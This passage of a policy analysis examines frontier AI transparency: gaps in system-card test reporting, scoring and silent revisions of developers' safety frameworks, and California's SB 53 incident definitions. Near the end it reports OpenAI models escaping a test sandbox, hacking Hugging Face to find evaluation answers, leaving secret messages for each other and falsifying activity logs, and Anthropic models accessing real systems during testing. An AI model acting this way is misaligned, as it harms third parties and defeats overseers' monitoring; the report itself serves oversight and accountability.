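In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a related remedy for test results in general. Their system traces each score to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind it, because a claim such as "99% on MATH" could refer to several different tests. They applied it to more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model-test combinations, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or maximum answer length.

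Developers' own reports gave the fewest required settings. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of the required settings and the developers supplied none. These figures may exaggerate the gap, because the researchers' software may have missed settings that the documents contain. Contradictions were rare, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

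Most of these results concern ordinary abilities such as mathematics and coding, where a wrong score might lead a customer to buy the wrong product. If the same settings are missing from a test for help with biological weapons, readers could be unable to tell whether the model can't help or the testers didn't try hard enough to make it help.

### Three cards on the same virology test

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cards date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and each company has released newer models since. They were among the most detailed cards of their time, and all three covered the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must troubleshoot laboratory procedures.

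| What the reader needs | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the test | Pick one correct answer | Pick every correct answer | Pick one correct answer |
| Human score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled margin of error | No | No | Yes |
| Sample question | No | No | No |
| Full account of prompting | No | No | No |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

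Readers can't rank the three models by their scores alone, because picking every correct answer is much harder than picking one. On the easier version, which the o3 card used, o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, so it looked no more capable. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version on both, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, but SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, and someone reading only the card would have had trouble seeing that the test might have been too easy to show an improvement.

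Google's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models. This comparison showed that the model had improved, but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts to Google's chart of six biology and chemistry tests. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, adding the expert scores makes the chart look much more worrying.

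Anthropic's card included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but no sample questions, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested factual knowledge or planning. With so few questions, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, while OpenAI kept its indicative thresholds internal. But Anthropic didn't explain which combination of test results would change its overall judgement.

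Of the 23 criteria in Reed and colleagues' summary, 16 were at least partly satisfied by at least one company's biology or chemistry tests in the three cards. The best-reported single test from OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best from Anthropic 11 of 23, and the best tests from Google 5 of 19. Each company could therefore improve its card considerably by reporting the kinds of details that a rival already publishes, which makes it hard to argue that those details are too secret or too expensive to report.

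These counts involve some judgement. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, the full team settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. If a test earned a perfect grade, SecureBio, another laboratory or a regulator would know exactly what to repeat. Not everyone could repeat it, though, because developers sometimes use private questions or versions of a model that the public can't access.

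### Missing, late and corrected cards

Reed and colleagues could compare only companies that had published enough to grade. Some others had released no report for their flagship model or had written too little about biological testing. Such gaps were legal in the United States in 2025. Under SB 53, a large developer now breaks the law if it omits the required summaries or publishes them late.

Having to publish a system card at release can lead to mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. The first version attributed a quotation to the wrong model, and its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, didn't match the latest version of Eleos's report. Anthropic listed both corrections at the front of the card. Without that list, readers of the first version would have to compare hundreds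 of pages to find the changes.

### Models used inside the company

A card published at release comes too late to inform the public about how the company used the model before then. Charnock and colleagues are most concerned about models that do privileged work, such as conducting AI research, creating training data or maintaining the systems the company uses to train its models. These include models that customers can also use, because the risk comes from a model's access inside the company.

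Many of the questions they want developers to answer call for a figure or another checkable fact:

- How long do models usually work without human direction: seconds, minutes, hours or days?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- What share of the company's internal computing use goes to these models?
- Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it?
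- Roughly how many employees have access, and which uses are forbidden?

Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 doesn't specify what a company's confidential summaries on internal use must disclose about these models. The EU Code is a little more specific, because it calls for information on how a company has used a model to develop or oversee other models.

Companies already volunteer some of this information. Anthropic disclosed that staff had widely used its Mythos model in the later stages of its development and that Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive on average. OpenAI disclosed that researchers had used its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Outsiders would need to know how Anthropic measured the productivity figure to check it. None of these statements covers how much of the models' work a human reviewed.

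Charnock and colleagues accept that some answers could expose research plans to rivals or lead rivals to speed up their automation. For the most sensitive facts, they suggest delays, averaged figures and private reports. They also propose reporting benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They note that the best models may be close to the maximum score on the recommended benchmarks, so these reports may become less useful. Answers to questions about human review and access would remain informative however capable the models became.

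Even good answers would need some outside testing. Charnock and colleagues describe how an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by reading a card.

### Whether readers have changed what developers do

The clearest recent case concerns a safeguard in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said in the model's system card, released on 9 June 2026, that new measures would make the model less effective at helping people develop rival frontier models. Unlike the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, these would "not be visible to the user". A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quoted the passage within an hour of the opening of the site's *System Card* thread. The LessWrong review treated the new safeguards as the main issue in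 the card and the first to address.

Anthropic revised the card on 11 June. According to the list of changes in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the earlier version described the initial form of these safeguards. The revised card describes a replacement that switches the user to one of Anthropic's Opus models and no longer differs in kind from Fable's other safeguards. Users could presumably now see when it applied. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that criticism from readers contributed to the change.

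Readers could object because the card was specific. If Anthropic had written only that it applied "additional safeguards where appropriate", nobody would have known from the card that some were hidden. But the case is more about fairness to users who build AI systems than about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic had already released the model when it changed a safeguard. It did not change a dangerous-capability test or a release date.

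Other examples are weaker still. The correction of Eleos's findings changed the text of a card. Readers can also compare a card with the company's promises, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. None of these cases shows a developer repeating a test for biological weapons, or postponing a release, because of what an outsider read in a card.

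Researchers could look for such an effect by tracking the missing details that Reed and colleagues reported to the companies' safety teams in 2025. If later cards include a sample question or a full account of the prompting, the criticism may have improved the reporting. To show that it also improved the testing, researchers would need evidence that a company changed how it ran a test, for example by switching to the harder version of the virology test after SecureBio recommended it.

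## Safety frameworks

A system card reports what a developer found when it tested one model, while a safety framework is supposed to settle in advance what the developer will do about such findings. The state laws require large developers to comply with their frameworks, so vague or changing wording now has legal consequences too.

### From a threshold to a decision

A framework links a capability threshold to a test, a safeguard and a decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes each step for a programming model that the company released in February 2026:

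1. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.
2. OpenAI ran three benchmarks. In one, which simulates attacks on a computer network, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor completed 8. It was the first model to pass OpenAI's warning levels on all three, so the company treated it as High without being certain that it was.
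3. The High rating called for safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and asked some heavy users to verify their identity.
4. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, found that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and the company released the model.

The last step is the hardest for an outsider to check. Expert testers spent 1,375 hours looking for jailbreaks that would work on all six sample requests, and found six such jailbreaks. OpenAI decided to fix them later instead of delaying the release, because it had other layers of protection. The framework set no limit on the number of jailbreaks, so a reader can't tell whether six was too many.

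Stelling and colleagues describe a stricter design in which each danger level has a matching safeguard level, and both are measurable. If a model reaches a danger level and the developer can't then reach the matching safeguard level, the developer pauses.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues took their standard from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They turned it into 65 weighted criteria and scored each of the twelve developers on all of them, giving reasons and suggested improvements with the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

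They also calculated what a developer would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54%.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Most of the twelve developers scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. In place of safeguards against loss of control, most described research they hoped to do. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive role resembling a chief risk officer.

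Many frameworks left the most important decisions open. Developers wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate", often without saying who would make the final decision. Several developers measured their risks against those of competitors, so a company could justify lower standards by pointing to a competitor's.

The low scores partly reflect the choice of standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices. The peer ceiling is a fairer comparison because it relies only on commitments that at least one AI developer has already made. It is probably a little too high, since the highest of twelve subjective scores will often be one that the graders marked generously. The scores also measure only whether a commitment appears in the text, not whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it.

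### Tracing 710 commitments

A developer can rewrite its framework after somebody has scored it. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found and asked whether a reader could learn from each company's own explanation what had changed. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

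A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Rewording with the same force didn't count. Zhu then read the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and put each material change in one of three groups:

- announced, if the account told readers that this commitment, or the class it belonged to, had changed in this direction
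- partially announced, if the account named the commitment or its class but not what had happened to it
- silent, if the account didn't identify the change at all

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Developers published an account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. These eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and silent changes, is 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 118/392, or 30%. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of any revision.

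A partial announcement can mislead. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions when it removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The table gives other examples from Zhu's data.

| Revision | Old commitment | New commitment | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause scaling or delay release if safety procedures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime | Silent |
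| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Silent |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting" the schedule |
| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Stated plainly |
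| xAI, June 2026 | Keep a model's dishonesty rate below one half on a named test | Apply unspecified acceptance criteria | None published |

xAI's edit turned an operational commitment into a categorical one. The old limit was generous, but anyone who could run the test could check it.

Some companies changed their safety framework files without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most corrected typos or links, but in March 2025 Meta deleted words from its framework's scope so that the framework no longer covered models that only matched the frontier.

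### Which way the changes went

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. On the strict reading, companies left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

The 75% figure leaves out new commitments, so it doesn't show that frameworks became weaker overall. Companies added 173, which together with the strengthened commitments makes about 250, slightly more than the 230 that were weakened. Comparing these totals doesn't settle the question either, because a promise to pause training matters more than several promises to hold meetings. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the share falls to 70%.

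The difference in openness appears only under the strict reading, because companies described weakenings less clearly than strengthenings but mentioned them about as often. Under the lenient reading, they did not mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a gap that could easily be chance. The strict result is also based on only 54 strengthenings, and the significance test treats changes within one revision as independent, although the same people probably wrote about all of them.

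Longer explanations were not clearly more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy ran to more than 14,000 words but left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced on the strict reading. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to be more complete, though eight pairs are too few to be sure. The most complete form was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. For one small Anthropic revision, Zhu found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying prose left two unannounced.

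### AI models as coders

These numbers call for caution mainly because Claude models did most of the coding. Zhu wrote the rules and reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, then accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. The same model then did three new runs, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any run differed from the existing codes. Zhu also had fresh copies of the model recode those rows without access to the earlier answers.

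These checks lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but they lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because many changes that Zhu had coded as silent were reclassified as partially announced. The lenient rate is therefore much less certain than its margin of error (26–35%) suggests.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had materially changed and in which direction. On whether the company had announced the change, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

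No human coded independently of Zhu, so the checks mostly show that similar models apply the same rules similarly. Claude is made by Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu published the texts, codes and instructions, so other researchers can repeat the work with human coders or other companies' models.

The rates also depend on whether commitments or sections are counted. If a company rewrites a section with ten commitments and explains only the general idea, that could count as ten unannounced changes. When Zhu counted sections instead, the strict rate was 49% and the lenient rate 20%.

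### A reason for the change, but no list

Zhu's main criticism of California's rule on framework changes is that developers must justify why they changed a framework, but the justification may not make clear what changed. The EU Code requires developers to keep a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, but a general description could satisfy that requirement too.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported in the changelog for its legal compliance document that it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers cannot tell from this whether any threshold rose or fell. They could find out by comparing the two versions, but when Zhu looked for the earlier texts, Anthropic had withdrawn them from the site that hosts the document.

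Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and its direction. This would make the duty operational, because anyone with the old and new texts could check the list for omissions. A redline would be easier to produce and harder to get wrong, but readers would have to find the important edits among minor ones such as punctuation fixes. The law could require both, and require developers to keep old versions online.

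### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, accused it of breaking its own safety framework. The accusation was an early test of whether SB 53 could hold a company to a loosely worded framework.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers protections against outside misuse and theft. If OpenAI uses the model heavily for its own research, the rating also triggers protections against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer or works against the developer's aims. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was rated High and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without the misalignment safeguards. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats the case as part of a pattern in which companies set aside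 safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said it meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous.

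OpenAI's system card gives the critics some support on the wording. In a note, OpenAI called the text "ambiguous" and acknowledged that readers could take it to require the safeguards for any internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, regardless of the model's autonomy. It promised to clarify the text in a later version. Zhu's list of framework versions, compiled by September 2026, contains no Preparedness Framework issued after that promise.

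Even on OpenAI's reading, nobody could check the result. The company wrote that it lacked robust tests and a threshold for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. According to the system card, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw GPT-5.3-Codex make new findings after tens of hours on difficult cybersecurity work. This makes a confident denial of long-range autonomy harder to accept, although the work was not a test of autonomy.

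OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and the company wrote that this monitoring would not be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal use. If the framework required safeguards against those risks, OpenAI had probably not met the requirement, so the case depended almost entirely on what one passage meant.

A more operational clause would have avoided most of the dispute. OpenAI could have written, for example, "If a model passes all three cyber tests and completes more than half of our eight-hour tasks unaided, staff may use it only under monitoring that can stop an action before it takes effect." OpenAI could still have chosen a lenient limit, but it would have had to set it before knowing the model's score.

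The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had disclosed the High rating and the limits of its monitoring.

### Renewed questions and the official response

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that OpenAI could no longer rely on the defence it gave in February, because those models had clearly worked alone for a long time. His argument applied to the newer models and did not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could do the same.

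The attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will then "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said that the models appeared to qualify. Johnston agreed but noted that they might not, because one route to Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were varied or serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating but promised a technical report.

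By then OpenAI had a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 and has designated for compliance with SB 53. Its top tier for cyber risk closely follows the Critical definition, but it contains no equivalent promise to halt development. In it, OpenAI says that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that a model "may be approved for continued development" if the risk is acceptable. The critics' strongest argument in July therefore concerned a promise in the first, voluntary framework.

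In September the Midas Project made a complaint that was easier to check. The new framework describes three risk tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI had published no tier for GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The company had instead rated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no loss-of-control category. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It could defend itself with the new framework's wording, in which it promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments, but does not expressly promise to publish each tier. That may not be a complete defence, because SB 53 separately requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments.

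No regulator or court has publicly ruled on the GPT-5.3-Codex accusation. In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It later opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

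California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies. But the complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, and its introduction concerns the July attack and later incidents.

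### Frameworks before and after January 2026

SB 53 led companies to write documents. xAI released a new version of its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, and renamed it a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which is close to the statute's term. Anthropic's first compliance framework is dated 19 December. OpenAI's came out on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect.

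It is harder to show that the commitments improved. The table uses Zhu's counts for the six traced revisions that companies published after 1 January 2026.

| Developer and month | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Microsoft, February | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta, April | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April | 6 | 10 | 11 |
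| xAI, June | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver, July | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| **Total** | **117** | **45** | **121** |

Weakenings made up 41% of all material changes in these revisions, compared with 57% in the six earlier ones. Much of this apparent improvement comes from Meta's 57 additions. Without Meta, the later share is 52%. Naver's additions also lower the share, and they are overcounted because only an English summary of its earlier framework was available for comparison.

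The revisions did not become easier to follow after SB 53 took effect. Among those with an account of their changes, the rate of unannounced change rose from 60% to 67% on the strict measure and from 23% to 35% on the lenient one. With only three revisions before and five after, this is no evidence that the law made accounts worse, but it gives some reason to doubt that the duty to publish a justification made them much better.

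xAI had explained little about its framework before the law, and its record since then is mixed. The December version made only nine material changes, eight of which added or strengthened a commitment. Six months later the company weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments, and Zhu found no published explanation. SB 53 requires a justification for a material modification, so the absence raises a question about compliance, although the statute doesn't define "material".

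Five other developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) each have only one labelled version in Zhu's collection, dated February 2025 or earlier. The law may not cover all of them, since coverage depends on computing power and, for the framework duty, revenue. But the law did not visibly lead many companies with only one published framework to release another.

### Anthropic's two documents

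Anthropic keeps its legally required and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage and loss of control. It sets out tiers of model capability in each area and describes safeguards, the protection of model weights and the response to incidents. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that much of this reflected "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

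Anthropic also argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. Two months after publishing its compliance framework, it issued version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, which dropped its unilateral commitments to pause training and to delete model weights if its security fell short. Anthropic explained the general decision at length. But SB 53 did not require it to, because the law's duty to justify changes applies to the compliance framework, and these commitments were in the voluntary policy.

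Other developers could use the same separation to put modest promises in the document that a state can enforce and more ambitious ones in a voluntary document. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to the voluntary document, but it would be harder to use against a company that openly changed its mind. A single document would make more promises enforceable, but it might also lead the company to make fewer of them.

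### New practice or old practice restated

OpenAI's compliance framework largely restates the company's existing approach. OpenAI described it as applying relevant parts of that approach to regulatory obligations. Its second cyber tier uses nearly the same words as the High threshold under which OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex three months earlier. OpenAI says only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, which would allow it to consult none.

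The new material includes tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls "exploratory", and a category for harmful manipulation. SB 53 doesn't list manipulation among its catastrophic risks, but the European rules cover it. Anthropic added early tiers for manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026. These additions are therefore better evidence of European than of Californian influence.

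The most direct evidence that regulation changed a commitment comes from Microsoft, which loosened one. It moved its regular discussion of the framework from every six months to at least every twelve, and said it did so to align with "regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the EU Code require a review about once a year, so Microsoft seems to have treated the legal minimum as the standard. Discussing the framework less often may do little harm, but developers could loosen more important commitments for the same reason.

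Anthropic and OpenAI both commit in their compliance frameworks to publish a changelog, with reasons for the changes, within 30 days of a material update. This is a modest gain. Both companies had already published changelogs voluntarily, so the law mainly makes it harder for them to stop.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The studies of water suppliers and power plants could compare firms that a rule covered with similar firms that it didn't, but SB 53 applied to every large frontier developer on the same day. The developers it left out are smaller or train less powerful models, so their frameworks would probably have changed differently even without the law. New York and Illinois won't provide a comparison group either, because their laws will mostly cover the same companies.

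Other pressures changed at about the same time. The EU Code came out five months before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI wrote one document to satisfy both. Models became more capable, which gave developers reasons to revise thresholds regardless of the law. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so some companies may have started to adapt before January. In that case, comparing the two years would understate the law's effect.

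Researchers could instead compare topics within the same framework. If commitments on topics that only SB 53 requires became more specific after it passed, while those on topics that only the EU Code requires did not, that would suggest SB 53 caused the change. The two sets of requirements overlap heavily, so there would be few topics to compare. Researchers could also apply Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria to the new versions of the frameworks, since the original scores date from just before SB 53 took effect.

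Either method would measure only text. Showing that safety work changed requires other evidence, such as the date a company first ran a test or installed a safeguard. OpenAI's monitoring of how its staff use Codex shows why those dates matter. The company described the system in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but had started it about five months earlier as an extension of existing work.

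## Incident reports

The definition of a reportable incident determines whether a developer must report anything at all, unlike the topics listed for a safety framework, which determine what the developer must write about. If hardly any event meets the definition, even the most exact reporting form is useless.

### What developers must report

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a developer must report four kinds of event:

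- somebody accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

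Deception doesn't count as an incident if it happens during a test designed to elicit it. The table compares the procedures in California's law with those in the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
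| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Recipient of the usual report | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Public access to reports | None | None |
| Anonymised annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

Both states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They don't ask for the model's name, the cause, the damage or the repair. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

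California's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has longer to report an incident. New York's 72-hour reporting period can start before the developer has formally decided that an incident took place, which makes it harder to delay a report by delaying the decision.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal that developers and members of the public can use to report incidents. California must review developers' reports and may review the public's. California and New York could also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule. New York would still receive copies of those reports, but California's law doesn't require developers to send copies.

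Other developers may not learn much from the annual summaries. There are so few frontier developers that almost any detail about a model could identify the company, and developers can't tell from a count of incidents alone what faults to look for in their own systems.

### Harm as a condition

The definition of an incident used to be wider. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyses the July draft, lists any unauthorised access to a model's weights as an incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. Loss of control counted if it caused financial loss or property damage, and deception counted without proof of added risk.

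By September the legislature had limited reportable thefts of weights to those that cause injury, removed property damage from the loss-of-control category, and limited reportable deception to cases that demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. In its analysis that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the limit to events that "actually result in harm" among the concessions to the bill's opponents. The report form became slightly more detailed over the same period, with a new question about internal use.

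The condition is hardest to defend for theft. Suppose a spy copies a model's weights in March and the developer finds out in April. The state could warn other developers then, but the law requires no report because nobody has been hurt yet. If criminals use the stolen model to injure someone two years later, the developer must report the theft then, assuming it learns of the connection. The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that timely reports would help the government respond if dangerous new abilities emerged, and a duty that begins with an injury is poorly suited to that purpose.

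There is a case for a narrow definition, since a small state office could drown in reports of minor test failures and developers might test less. But a definition based on harm can leave the office with almost nothing to read. Suppose frontier developers together have 20 serious containment failures a year, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of injuring someone. The chance that no failure injures anyone in five years is:

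(199/200)^100 ≈ 0.61

The state would therefore have a 61% chance of receiving no loss-of-control reports in a period with 100 failures, any of which might have revealed a fault that other developers shared.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the first major test of the definition. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards off, when the models broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the evaluation. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

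Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) also shows Snow acknowledging that the state knew about this and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta because the companies had chosen to disclose them. When the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether the portal had received any reports, Snow didn't answer directly.

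Nobody is known to have stolen a frontier model's weights or been injured in the attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the event counted as deception. The law's exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

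In late August, after Snow's testimony, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published a report on the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the models had left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving a developer to avoid its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with reduced safeguards encourages such behaviour, or that the event didn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Its witness at the hearing declined to classify the incident legally while the company was still investigating. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, but that doesn't explain why this one wasn't.

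Even people close to the law describe the definition inaccurately. The legislators' briefing paper mentions only deaths, injuries and damage above $1 billion, omitting deception. Bauer-Kahan described loss of control as reportable only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, although under the statute one actual injury is enough. A developer's lawyers will read the text more carefully, but they have a reason to decide doubtful cases against reporting.

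On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general, none of them from California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They based their account of the attack on "public reporting" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of material, including records of earlier intrusions, staff concerns about testing and the company's monitoring procedures. They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop this kind of test until it showed it could run one safely.

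The attorneys general based their demands on general consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Their list is a good guide to what an investigator wants after an incident, and most of it goes well beyond the four fields on California's form. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

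OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and published the results on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's witness told California legislators that the company had halted the testing, notified the organisations and asked an outside group to review what had happened.

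This is the clearest example so far of one frontier developer's disclosure changing another's safety behaviour. Anthropic could act because OpenAI had published what happened. If OpenAI had sent the same facts to California in confidence, Anthropic might not have learned them until the state's first annual summary in 2027, if at all.

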